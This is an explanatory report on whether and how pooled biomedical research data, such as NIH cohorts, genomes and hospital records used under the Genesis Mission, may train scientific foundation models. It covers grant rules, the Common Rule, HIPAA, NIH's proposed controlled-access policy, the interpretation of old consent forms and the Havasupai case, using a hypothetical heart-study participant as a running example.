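# Consent, provenance and withdrawal when pooled research data trains scientific AI

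## What is being pooled, and why permission is in question

A scientific foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad scientific data and that researchers adapt to many research tasks. Such a model needs more data than any one laboratory has, so its builders combine datasets from separate studies into one training set, known as pooled data. Governments are the obvious suppliers because decades of public grants have paid for large stores of genomes, health records, cell measurements and protein structures. Much of the biomedical data came from volunteers and patients. Many of them agreed to narrower uses than training a general model, and some were never asked about AI. Whether their data may be used for training, and on what terms, depends on research ethics, privacy law, old contracts and what engineers can do to a model after training it.

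### The Genesis Mission and what it has delivered

In the United States, the present push began with the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025. It put the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, in charge of a platform that would use federal scientific datasets to "train scientific foundation models". Two of the order's requirements bear on permission. Within 120 days, by late March 2026, the Secretary of Energy had to identify a first set of data and models, with metadata and "provenance tracking" (a way to trace each dataset to its source). He also had to plan how to bring in data from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and approved companies.

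The order also calls for data-use and model-sharing agreements with outside partners and for compliance with privacy law, but it does not contain the word "consent". Under its last section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a research participant with a complaint would have to rely on some other law.

There is little public record of the Department of Energy's work on the 120-day duties. The department does not seem to have published a list of the initial data assets. The closest thing is an April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, in which the department promises access control, licensing, auditability and digital provenance. The fact sheet covers the department's own data and those of its nuclear weapons agency, but does not mention university studies or medical cohorts.

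Other parts of the mission moved faster. In July the department showed its platform in a pre-recorded video and promised 278 research teams access to models, computing and national laboratory datasets, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). In August it began work on open-weight models for science, the first with the company Arcee (Department of Energy, 2026). Anyone may download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learns in training. By the first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 297 projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating agencies, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer.

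The Genesis Mission's data are less ready than its computers. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, said a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI. Congress had not yet passed the mission's funding for 2027. The delay may be good for reviewers, because most decisions about which human data to include seem to have yet to be made.

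Those data will come largely through the Bio Genesis Mission, the branch led by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. NIH launched it on 22 July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published the same day, lists some of the inputs. The health department would open secure access to the nation's "longitudinal health cohorts", groups of volunteers whom researchers follow for years, and combine them with federal data on chemical exposure to look for the causes of chronic disease. The Department of Veterans Affairs would use its health records and the genomes of the Million Veteran Program to train models that detect disease earlier. These were all plans, and NIH has work to do before it can deliver. Chris Kinsinger, one of its data officials, said in September that much of what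 researchers need is scattered across NIH's 27 institutes and centres, MeriTalk reported.

In October, NIH entered a partnership with Biohub, the non-profit research institute that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund. NIH (2026) said the aim was to build models that predict how cells respond to disease and to possible treatments. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) put the total at $1.8 billion, of which Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta together provide $300 million. NIH is contributing existing datasets, produced with more than $500 million in earlier federal spending, and Biohub will help to standardise them for training. The partners intend the result to be an open resource. Many cell measurements start with tissue from a donor, even though they sound less personal than health records.

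Officials have mostly responded to worries about patient data by promising security. In NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called scepticism healthy and promised responsible governance and data security from the start. In a letter urging NIH and the mission to work together, the Office of Rep. Harder asked for cybersecurity and privacy safeguards around patient-level data. Good security controls who can access a record, but it doesn't settle whether the person in the record agreed to the use.

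### The scale, and one participant

All of Us, an NIH programme that recruits volunteers across the United States, shows how large these stores can be. On 30 June 2026, NIH opened data from more than 747,000 participants to researchers, including more than 535,000 whole genomes linked to nearly 482,000 electronic health records (NIH, 2026). Nearly 23,000 researchers have published from the programme's data, and 86% of its participants come from groups that medical research has historically underrepresented. The White House did not name All of Us among the inputs to Genesis, though it is plainly the kind of cohort described. Researchers have already trained models on All of Us data without waiting for Genesis. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) describes two health-record foundation models trained on data from about 255,000 All of Us participants and records from 2.6 million patients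 of a New York medical centre.

Older cohorts are harder cases than All of Us, which NIH designed from the beginning as a resource for many researchers. A hypothetical participant, Lorraine, joined an NIH-funded heart study at a university hospital in 2008, when she was fifty-two. She gave blood, answered questions about smoking and her father's heart attack, and signed a form that described research on heart disease and told her she could leave at any time. Sequencing every volunteer's whole genome was far too expensive then, but some years later the investigators sequenced her frozen blood, replaced her name with a code, and deposited the genome in an NIH repository. Lorraine is now seventy. Because the health department wants cohorts like hers, her genome has become a candidate for training without anyone having to consider her individually.

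### How training differs from the study she joined

The heart study's investigators had a specific question to answer. They compared volunteers who developed heart disease with those who did not, estimated how much various factors mattered, and published their results. If Lorraine had left halfway through, they could have deleted her row from the table and run the analysis again.

To train a foundation model on health records, for example, builders turn each person's record into a chronological sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. The model receives the beginning of a sequence and predicts the next event. Software compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this for each event and each person in the training set. One of the two models in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer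 Detection* learned this way, while the other learned to predict the time until a given event. With genomes, builders can hide stretches of the sequence and train the model to fill them in.

This kind of training is called "self-supervised" because the record supplies both the question and the answer, so nobody has to label the data. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) includes self-supervision among the key characteristics of a foundation model, along with adaptability and independence from any one task. Other researchers then train the model a little further and use it as what the National Academies call a "base" for other applications, such as detecting early cancer.

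So an ethics board has no definite use to compare with Lorraine's form. It can judge whether "research on heart disease" covers a proposal to study arrhythmia, but not whether it covers a base that may later be used for cancer screening, drug design or something nobody has thought of yet. Her record is also pooled with records from many other studies, each with its own consent form and promises. When builders filter such sets, they usually do so on technical grounds. In the cancer work, they dropped patients with fewer than 20 coded entries, which were too few to learn from. Filtering by consent would require a field recording what each person agreed to, which old datasets often lack.

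Biobanks, which store samples and data for later research, have shared them with outside scientists for decades, so AI is not to blame for reuse by strangers. This sharing was usually tolerable because, as *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains, a review board checks whether each new use falls within what participants accepted. A foundation model can weaken that check, because one board may approve the training and later users can then work with the weights without ever applying for Lorraine's record. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* bars approved users, for now, from sharing generative models trained on controlled genomic data with anyone who lacks the same approval. Nogel (2026), in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, points out that scientists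 can also reanalyse a stored genome repeatedly as models improve, and that a finding may come to matter to a person's health long after they gave the sample.

Withdrawal is harder once a model has been trained. The repository can still delete Lorraine's file, which prevents future use, but the model has no row of hers to delete. Her genome changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, as did everybody else's, and those weights stay as they are unless someone retrains the model without her or finds a way to approximate that. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*, which concerns mental health data from phones and sensors, contains the same warning about withdrawal. Lorraine's 2008 form promised that she could leave at any time, but the people who wrote it were surely thinking of deleting her row from a table.

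### The basic terms

Specific consent is permission for one described study, and on a strict reading it is what Lorraine gave. Broad consent is permission for a wide class of future studies, with some form of oversight. UK Biobank, which holds data on about half a million people, uses broad consent. Its founders could not foresee every use, so they asked for consent to "research in general" that fitted the biobank's health purpose, as *Consent and its discontents* recounts. The philosopher Heather Widdows warned that this approach would work only if the safeguards around it worked. In the United States, the main federal regulation on research with people, the Common Rule, did not expressly allow broad consent for later research on identifiable data until its 2018 revision, ten years after Lorraine signed. A third model, dynamic consent, lets participants review and change their permission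 over time, usually online. The review *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) found that it was still mostly at pilot scale.

De-identified data are data from which names and other listed identifiers have been removed. The All of Us research program takes roughly this approach. Researchers see a code in place of a name, and only a few people hold the list that connects the two, according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A genome is itself distinctive, though, so someone who has another sample of a participant's DNA, or a relative's, may be able to trace the coded copy back to the participant.

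Controlled access means that a repository releases data only to approved users, for an approved purpose, under a signed agreement. Much sharing looks controlled but does not meet this definition. In December 2025, NIH proposed a policy to specify which types of human data need controlled access (NIH, 2025). The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, notes that a repository relying on user registration alone would not qualify. A secure research environment is a related arrangement in which approved users analyse data on a computing platform but may not take the data away.

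A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from, the conditions on it and what anyone has done to it since. The Energy Department's data team says it wants traceability for reuse, verification and reproducibility, which are a scientist's reasons. Lorraine also needs the record to keep the terms of her form attached to her genome through every copy and conversion, or the person who assembles the training set will have no way to know them.

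### Who has a stake

Participants do not necessarily object to broad use of their data. In *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, patients with inflammatory rheumatic diseases agreed at very high rates even to the items about biological samples. But they were answering for one research platform whose own board decides on access, which is quite different from training a model whose weights may be shared elsewhere. Participants' willingness can also fade. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* describes a controversy in 2024 and 2025 over the use of UK Biobank data in insurance-related and embryo-screening research, which was far from the treatment of disease that donors had in mind.

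Communities have interests separate from those of their individual members. A finding about the genetics of a small population affects people in it who never joined a study.

The hospital that enrolled Lorraine made the promises, and she will ring the hospital if she hears about the model. Funders such as NIH want the most science from data they have already paid for. They must also keep volunteers willing to take part, which costs money. The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) reports that the budget of All of Us has fallen by 72% since 2023, which is unlikely to help the programme stay in touch with three quarters of a million people. Model builders, public and commercial, need to know before an expensive training run that they will not have to undo it.

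Patients who could benefit are easy to forget because most of them have signed no consent form. Bhattacharya described their experience of research timelines as "years spent waiting for answers", and leaving data out harms some of them more than others. Almost everyone in UK Biobank has white European ancestry, and findings from such data often fail to carry over to other groups, as The Next Web notes. All of Us, by contrast, has already helped to uncover gene variants that lower the risk of kidney disease in people of African ancestry. A reviewer who excludes every doubtful dataset may end up with a model that works worst for the people research has neglected most.

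### The questions her case raises

Before loading Lorraine's genome, the team must find out which rules apply to it, since the grant, the hospital, the repository and her state may each have added some. It must then read the 2008 consent form and decide whether "research on heart disease" covers training a general model. If it does not, the team must choose between asking her again, seeking a lawful way to proceed without asking, and leaving her out. If she stays in, the team must decide who should hold the data and whether the model's builders can work on them without taking a copy. It must also decide how to record where her genome came from and what conditions came with it, so that a stranger can check in ten years.

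Once the model exists, the team must decide whether it can share the weights, which Lorraine's genome helped shape, with other laboratories, companies or everybody. If she later reads about the model and asks to withdraw, the hospital will need a truthful answer. If a company uses the model to develop a profitable heart drug, will she, the other volunteers or their communities receive any benefit?

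## Finding out which rules attach to each dataset

The rules for a pooled training set are the rules that applied to each dataset before pooling. A team has to look for them in the grant that paid for the work, the federal rules on research with people, hospital privacy law, and any agreement the repository makes its users sign. Lorraine's genome is covered by rules from nearly all of these sources. Very few rules may apply to a bacterial genome, and finding that out early saves a lot of work.

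### What the grant settles

When a university produces data with federal money, section 200.315 of the government-wide grant rules (eCFR, *Intangible property*) lets the government "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use" them, and authorise others to use them "for Federal purposes". A university therefore cannot refuse the Department of Energy a grant-funded dataset for the Genesis Mission simply because it owns the data. The department's power to pass the data on to companies is less certain, since the section does not define federal purposes. Training an open scientific model at a national laboratory would probably qualify, but a company training a commercial model would have a harder case.

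But Lorraine was not a party to the grant. The licence governs what the university owes the government, and gives the university no authority to break a promise it made to her. The section also lets the university withhold some information when someone requests research data under freedom-of-information law, including medical information that would invade a person's privacy and anything that could identify a participant.

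The grant rules may soon change. In May the White House budget office, OMB (2026), proposed a rewrite that would, among other changes, bar recipients from spending federal money on collaborations with certain foreign countries and entities. Congress has blocked the office from finishing the rewrite until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). A team that signs data agreements this winter should note which version of the rules each agreement cites.

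NIH adds its own conditions. Its Data Management and Sharing Policy requires anyone seeking funding for research that will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. NIH (2026) restated this in February when it revised the plan's format, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) followed in July. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, grant holders have had to describe their progress on sharing in their regular reports since 1 October, and holders of career development awards no longer need a plan. Old plans are worth reading because the original format had a heading for limits on access and reuse, where a careful investigator would have recorded what the consent forms ruled out. Lorraine's study began about fifteen years before the policy took effect, so it may never have had a plan.

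Public-access rules mostly concern publications. In *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, Nelson (2022) advised federal agencies to make papers and their supporting data free to the public without delay, so far as the law allows. NIH (2024) then replaced its 2008 policy with one that requires NIH-funded authors to send each accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, a free archive, which releases it on the day of publication. This gives model builders access to many articles, but not to the records of the people studied in them.

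The Department of Energy expects teams with Genesis grants to write a data-sharing plan, publish their papers free of charge and release their software and models under open-source licences, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation with Data Governance Principles for Federally Funded Research* (2026). A team that trained a generative model on controlled-access genomes could not release it under such a licence while NIH bars the team from sharing such models with unapproved users.

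These rules are terms between a funder and a grant holder about what scientists must share, usually with other scientists, and none of them supplies Lorraine's consent. In its *Request for Information* (2026) on giving study results to volunteers, NIH acknowledged that its efforts had "largely focused on sharing data with the scientific community". A university can therefore have a duty to share data that some of its participants never agreed to share, and in that case their consent should limit what the university deposits.

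### Whether the Common Rule applies

The Common Rule requires ethics review, and usually informed consent, when federal agencies conduct or fund research on people. The health department, the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs have all adopted it, so it covers the main agencies in the Genesis Mission. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that uses its own money to train a model on data it has bought.

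The rule protects "human subjects". A living person is a human subject if a researcher deals with them directly and studies the resulting information or samples, as the heart study did when it took Lorraine's blood, or if a researcher obtains or uses identifiable private information about them. Private information includes whatever a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay confidential, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is.

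The modelling team never meets Lorraine, so whether she counts as a human subject in its work depends on whether her data are identifiable to that team. A genome file can be identifiable in the hospital office that keeps the list matching names to codes, but not in a national laboratory that has only the codes. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rule for the health department, has long taken this view of coded data, provided the data were not collected for the new project and the researchers cannot get the list. Under those conditions, training a model on hundreds of thousands of genomes may legally involve no human subjects.

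Whether a genome counts as identifiable depends largely on the word "readily". A modelling team cannot readily trace Lorraine's genome to her if it has no DNA profile from her or a relative and has promised not to look for one. For now, a coded genome generally still counts as non-identifiable, but when the agencies revised the rule, they committed to re-examining what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

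Suppose the team does receive identifiable data. It may still qualify for an exemption covering secondary research, which means research on data or samples that somebody collected for another purpose. The exemption applies in any of these situations:

- The identifiable information is publicly available.
- The researcher sees identifiable records but writes down nothing that would readily identify anyone, and agrees not to contact or re-identify the people concerned.
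- The research only involves collecting and analysing health information, and HIPAA, the health privacy law, already regulates the use.
- A federal agency, or someone acting for it, studies information that the government collected for purposes other than research, under federal privacy statutes.

There are separate exemptions for research under broad consent.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has offered two kinds of data, and the reason each was collected affects which rules apply. The government collected veterans' health records to provide medical care, so research on the records could fall under the government-data exemption. It collected the Million Veteran Program's genomes for research, so that exemption would not cover them, and the department would have to rely on coding, another exemption or the veterans' consent.

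When a project is exempt or involves no human subjects, an ethics board may never consider whether Lorraine would have agreed to it. Her main protection is then the repository's terms. Before a hospital deposits a genome with NIH, it specifies limits on later use, based on the consent form or set by its ethics board. Approved users must follow these data-use limitations even if the Common Rule no longer applies to their work.

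### Hospital records under HIPAA

HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It stops applying to a record once the hospital has de-identified it in one of two ways. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed identifiers, such as names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers, and must have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the rest. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

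Safe Harbor suits health-record models poorly because it removes every date more precise than a year, along with most geographic detail below the state level. A model that predicts a patient's next diagnosis needs the order and spacing of events, so its developers have good reason to prefer Expert Determination. Under that method, a hospital might shift all of one patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the gaps between them. Lawyers also disagree about whether a genome falls under the last item on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, a catch-all for any other unique characteristic.

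Data can also meet one standard without clearly meeting another. NIH's genomic policy requires de-identification under both HIPAA and the Common Rule. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, a collection of 142 responses to a draft data policy, Kayte Spector-Bagdady of the University of Michigan complained that nobody has explained how the two fit together. It is unclear whether a hospital that removes HIPAA's 18 identifiers must also make sure that nobody could readily ascertain the patients' identities, or whether a "very small" risk of identification means that a researcher cannot readily ascertain them. She expects some institutions to share too little and others to choose the weakest reading. She also proposed that de-identification certificates should expire, because new datasets and better AI keep making it easier to identify people. This is a good idea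 for pooled data in particular, since a training set may stay in use for years after an expert has assessed its parts.

Eric Rosenthal and Barbara Evans pointed out to NIH that hospitals now do much of their research on patient records under the exemption for research that HIPAA regulates, so HIPAA governs later sharing as well. Many of NIH's repositories are older than the exemption and, they argued, cannot manage data on HIPAA's terms. A hospital that deposits such records keeps its duties under HIPAA and any stricter state law. A record's presence in a federal repository therefore does not prove that the hospital was free to put it there.

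### What a Certificate of Confidentiality protects

A Certificate of Confidentiality protects participants mainly against courts and the police. Its holder must not disclose participants' identifiable, sensitive information in a legal proceeding without their consent, and may share it with people outside the research only in limited circumstances. NIH now issues certificates automatically for the research it funds. In 2008, Lorraine's investigators would have had to apply for one.

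The definition of "identifiable" for Certificates of Confidentiality is broader than the Common Rule's. It includes data that carry even a very small risk that someone could work out a person's identity by combining them with other sources. A certificate can therefore cover a coded genome that the Common Rule does not. NIH obtained one for dbGaP, its main repository for studies linking genes to traits, according to the comment from the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU).

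A certificate would help dbGaP resist a subpoena for Lorraine's genome, but it would not stop an approved team from training a model on the genome, because certificates permit disclosure to other scientific research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. Certificates also have not reassured everyone about access by the government itself. One anonymous commenter, a former biomedical researcher, told NIH that the draft policy had led them to revoke permission for research on their medical records, because they feared that the Justice Department or other agencies could reach the data once federal repositories held it. APLU asked NIH to spell out any exceptions that would allow such disclosures, so that universities could include them in their consent forms.

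### The rules NIH has proposed

These comments respond to NIH's December 2025 proposal for a new Controlled-Access Data Policy and revisions to its 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy.

The new policy would require NIH-supported researchers to protect 11 types of human data throughout their life, even when nobody shares them. Four are biological measurements across a whole system: genomic, epigenomic (chemical changes that affect how genes work), transcriptomic (the RNA that cells produce) and proteomic (proteins). The others are:

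- covered personal identifiers, meaning certain combinations of details such as government ID numbers and account names
- precise location, to within 1,000 metres
- biometric identifiers
- personal health data
- personal financial data
- individual-level data from clinical trials
- images of the face or head.

NIH took many of the definitions from the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data.

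Researchers could share these types without access controls only if federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises open sharing, or if participants gave consent that explicitly states that their data will be shared openly without controls. If they rely on consent, the institution must also find that the risk is very low. A form that mentions sharing with "other researchers" would presumably not be enough. For unlisted types, institutions would have to consider controls where, for example, a consent form limits later use.

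Data that researchers shared before the policy takes effect would need a risk assessment but not controls, so the open cell data that model builders already use could stay open. Much of the data for the open resource that NIH is building with Biohub would be transcriptomic. If the policy took effect as drafted, new NIH-supported measurements from human donors could go into such a resource only with explicit consent to open sharing or under another exception.

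The revised genomic policy would apply only to human data. Any study with genomic data from 100 or more people would count as large-scale and have to meet the policy's requirements on consent and sharing. Smaller studies would still fall under the new controlled-access policy and the general data-sharing policy. For samples or cell lines that date from after 2015, participants must have consented to research use and sharing. Without that consent, "the data cannot be shared". This is stricter than the Common Rule, which often requires no consent for research on coded samples.

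Lorraine gave her blood in 2008, so the post-2015 condition would not protect her. Her genome is also in an NIH repository, so the exemption for data already shared would apply to it. The repository's existing agreement would still restrict its use, but the proposed changes would add almost nothing for the older cohorts whose consent is most doubtful.

The draft does not mention AI. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) urged NIH to say when AI systems may be trained on controlled genomic data, because AI laboratories increasingly want these data. AMIA (2026), the professional association for medical informatics, wanted explicit support for reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. NIH has not finalised either part, and in late November Harvard Medical School still listed the proposals as under consideration. The wait may be long, because the Association of American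 Medical Colleges (AAMC) has asked NIH to publish a complete draft of the genomic policy for comment before finalising it. Until NIH acts, a team must follow the 2014 genomic policy and the terms of each repository.

### The main objections

Many commenters thought the draft covered too much. APLU noted that NIH had borrowed the Justice Department's data types but left out that rule's exemption for federally funded research. The University of Pittsburgh objected that the controls would apply to tiny amounts of data, such as one ZIP code that a coordinator writes down to check whether a participant can join a local trial. It wanted NIH to match its strictest controls to the sensitivity and quantity of the data. As a warning, the Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences cited NIH's 2014 decision to extend its definition of clinical trials to basic behavioural research, which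 the agency took twelve years to reverse.

Cost was another common complaint. NIH would require the security standard NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. The government designed that standard, which has 110 controls, for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified information. APLU reported one university's estimate that bringing a single repository up to standard would cost $2 million to $5 million, and then $500,000 to $1 million a year. Another university expected to pay $30,000 a year for each user. Pittsburgh, which has a certified computing environment, put the cost for a project with three users at a little over $32,000 a year, about a third as much per person. A small college would struggle to pay even that. *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (Randolph, 2026) reports that the federation of biology societies doubted whether existing repositories could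 handle the extra demand. NIH already has security standards for its own controlled repositories and is phasing them in.

The sharpest scientific dispute concerns cell data. LungMAP, a consortium that maps the cells of the lung, told NIH that the draft could affect more than 90% of its data products and tools. Researchers download its open files hundreds or thousands of times a month, but in seven years only five outsiders have gained approval to use its controlled data. That is very few, though the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the open and controlled files contain different things and many researchers may never have wanted the controlled ones.

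LungMAP considers it largely hypothetical that anyone could identify a donor from measurements other than DNA or RNA sequences. ASHG agreed that these measurements are currently less risky than genomes. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, however, warned that some single-cell data and raw protein data could identify individuals. It proposed keeping raw individual records under controlled access and releasing summaries and other low-risk data openly. That would be a reasonable compromise for training, though model builders who want individual cells would still have to apply for access to many of them.

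The draft also drew objections over old consents. Pittsburgh has collections of de-identified data from people who can no longer be contacted, and often nobody can match a record to its consent form, so explicit consent to open sharing is impossible to obtain. The American Academy of Ophthalmology overstated the problem when it said that the draft would prohibit all sharing without each patient's consent and so stall medical AI. The new policy would require this consent only for open sharing. Pittsburgh could still place its old collections under controlled access, but it would have to pay for that.

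AAMC found direct conflicts between NIH's position and the Common Rule. For instance, NIH would look for the consent of the next of kin before using samples from someone who has died, whereas the Common Rule covers only living people. NIH's position here seems closer to what families would expect, but a hospital cannot plan around two contradictory rules.

A few commenters wanted more control. The bioethicists Steven Joffe and Holly Fernandez Lynch asked NIH to extend controls to data on the microbes and viruses that live in people's bodies, because such data can reveal a sexually transmitted infection or stigmatise a whole group.

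### Sorting five sources

A team might want to train one model on protein structures, an open cell atlas, the controlled cohort that includes Lorraine, de-identified hospital records and the genomes of other species. The table covers the case where NIH paid for all of these datasets except the hospital records.

| Source | Duties | Who enforces them | What is left unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures in an open archive | Grant terms on sharing; the archive's licence. There is usually no participant, so the Common Rule and HIPAA do not apply. | NIH; the archive | Mostly questions of credit and profit, such as what a company owes the laboratories |
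| Open cell atlas | The donors' consent and the ethics review at collection; grant terms. Under the NIH draft, new human data would need controlled access or explicit consent to open sharing. | The collecting institution's ethics board; the Office for Human Research Protections; NIH | The purpose of each download, since users need no approval |
| Controlled genome cohort | The repository's user agreement, data-use limitations and security standards; any Certificate of Confidentiality; consent for samples from after 2015 | NIH and its access committees; the approved user's institution | Ethics review of the training, if the team cannot identify anyone |
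| De-identified hospital records | HIPAA until de-identification is complete; after that, mainly the hospital's contract and any state law | The health department's Office for Civil Rights; the hospital; state authorities | Notice to patients, their consent and their withdrawal |
| Non-human genomes | A data-sharing plan; sometimes international rules on genetic sequence data | NIH; the country of origin, where such rules apply | Human information in samples of microbes that came from people |

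The hospital records reveal more about people's lives than almost anything else in the table, but after de-identification they come with some of the lightest duties. If the contract doesn't address re-identification, federal privacy law may not stop a buyer from attempting it. The team should ask the hospital which de-identification route it used, when it did so, and what the contract forbids. If the hospital used Expert Determination, the team should also ask for the expert's report, since the expert may have assumed a particular recipient or use.

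The team can start on the cohort without applying for access, because dbGaP's public pages summarise each study's design and files, as NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) describes. Researchers need to request access only for individual records. With access, the team must follow the data-use limitation, though enforcement may be weaker than it appears from the table. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH proactively monitor whether users comply with its rules on human genomic data. ASHG called on NIH to publish its penalties for misuse.

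Most non-human genomes are easy to classify. MIT's libraries pointed out, though, that the draft would remove them from the genomic policy without saying clearly when researchers should share them. A microbial genome from a patient's gut is harder to classify because it is not human DNA but came from a human sample, so Joffe and Lynch wanted NIH to decide which rules apply.

The team also has to check the rules again whenever it links two sources. Linking the health department's cohorts to chemical-exposure data, for example, would require knowing roughly where each volunteer lived. Safe Harbor removes most of that detail, and a location accurate to within 1,000 metres is on NIH's proposed list. ASHG defended using ZIP codes in research on environmental exposure, but wanted a minimum population for each one and no codes that overlap tribal land. If a hospital adds ZIP codes to records an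 expert has already cleared, it needs a new determination for the combined file, because the expert assessed the risk without them.

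## Reading old consents to see whether they cover training

Once the team knows which rules apply to each dataset, it has to read the consent forms that the people in the data signed. This matters even for coded records that fall outside the Common Rule, because the repository's limits on Lorraine's genome are only as strict as the hospital's reading of her form. People writing consent forms in 2008 weren't thinking of foundation models, so a reviewer has to work out what the forms' general wording permits.

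### What to look for in the form

The reviewer should first check which version of the consent form each volunteer signed. Investigators revise their forms during a long study, so two volunteers in one cohort may have signed different versions, and one may have agreed to genetic research that the other's form didn't mention. The reviewer needs every version with its dates. The study protocol and the letters to the ethics board also help, because they often explain what the investigators meant by a vague phrase.

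Most forms name a purpose, but the purpose is not always a limit. "We will use your blood only to study heart disease" rules out a general model. Without "only", the sentence describes a plan, and the investigators may have left other uses open or not thought about them. "Medical research" is a broader purpose, but it would still not cover a model that a genealogy company adapts to sell ancestry reports.

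The next question is who may use the data. Many older forms mention "the study doctors" or "other researchers". A volunteer who read "other researchers" in 2008 probably pictured a professor at another university, not a technology company that would keep a copy of the resulting model.

Older consent forms often don't mention profit. Since its 2018 revision, the Common Rule has required investigators, when appropriate, to tell people whether their samples may earn a commercial profit and whether they will share in it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). If an older form doesn't mention profit, that doesn't show either that the investigators ruled it out or that the volunteers accepted it.

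Promises about privacy vary in strength. An outside modelling team can keep a promise to remove names, since it works with coded records, but not a promise that nobody outside the study would see the data. "We will keep your information confidential" falls between the two. Training in a secure research environment may keep that promise, but releasing the model could still break it through memorisation, in which a model retains particular training records that someone can sometimes recover.

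Withdrawal clauses need the same care. "You may leave at any time" may mean only that the clinic will stop inviting Lorraine to appointments, whereas "we will destroy your data if you ask" is a promise about the data. HHS, the federal health department, gives guidance on this in its advisory committee's 2017 recommendations on broad consent. After someone withdraws a broad consent, investigators may generally keep using the data once they have removed the identifiers. But if they promised no future use, they should keep that promise even for de-identified data. A reviewer who finds such a promise should ask whether the team could still keep it after training a model on the data.

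Forms from studies that began under the revised rule, in force since January 2019, are easier to interpret. Investigators who collect identifiable information or samples must tell volunteers either that they might remove the identifiers and then use or share the data for future research without asking again, or that they will not use or share the data for future research even with the identifiers removed. A form with the second statement excludes training.

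### A new method or a new purpose

If a consent form names heart disease without saying "only", and allows sharing with other researchers, whether it covers training depends on what kind of activity training is.

One view is that training is a research method. Lorraine's investigators never promised to use particular statistics. They may have moved since 2008 from testing a few genes to scanning whole genomes, and few ethics boards would have made them ask every volunteer for permission again. A neural network that predicts heart attacks from the same records does the same job as the regression it replaces. People who take this view can add that others have always been able to use research results for their own ends. A drug company or an insurer may use a published link between a gene and heart disease, and nobody thinks this voids the original consent.

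The other view is that consent is given for a purpose, and a general model has no particular purpose until somebody adapts it. On this view, the comparison with published findings fails because the heart study's investigators chose which questions to study, so their findings stayed within the subject Lorraine had agreed to. Nobody makes that choice in self-supervised training. To fill in a hidden stretch of a genome, a model has to learn which variants tend to occur together. These patterns differ between populations, so a model trained for heart research will also learn something about ancestry, and about psychiatric diagnoses if the records include them.

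Each view is right about some projects. A team that trains on heart cohorts, keeps the weights in a secure environment and uses them only to study heart disease has adopted a new method. A team that builds a base model for any biomedical task has a new purpose under Lorraine's form, though the same model might fall within the old purpose for a volunteer who agreed to "any health research". So the reviewer needs the training plan to judge a consent, especially the part about who will receive the weights and for which tasks. If the team later decides to publish the weights, the reviewer has to read the forms again.

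### The Havasupai case

Arizona State University faced a similar dispute over blood samples long before anyone trained foundation models. The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, have high rates of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, university researchers collected blood from tribal members. They met the Tribal Council several times and obtained its approval, but the tribe alleged that they never mentioned any research other than diabetes. English was not the members' main language, and many did not speak it (Chicago-Kent College of Law, *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe*, 2009). Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* puts the number of donors at roughly 100, while the tribe alleged that researchers took nearly 400 samples from more than 180 people, according to *Informed consent process at center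 of another suit*.

The written consent form was much broader than the conversations with donors. According to Stanford Law School, it allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", while the donors believed they were helping to find a cure for diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and shared them with other institutions. The migration work contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins. The geneticist responsible has said she had permission for wider genetic studies, according to *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA* (2010).

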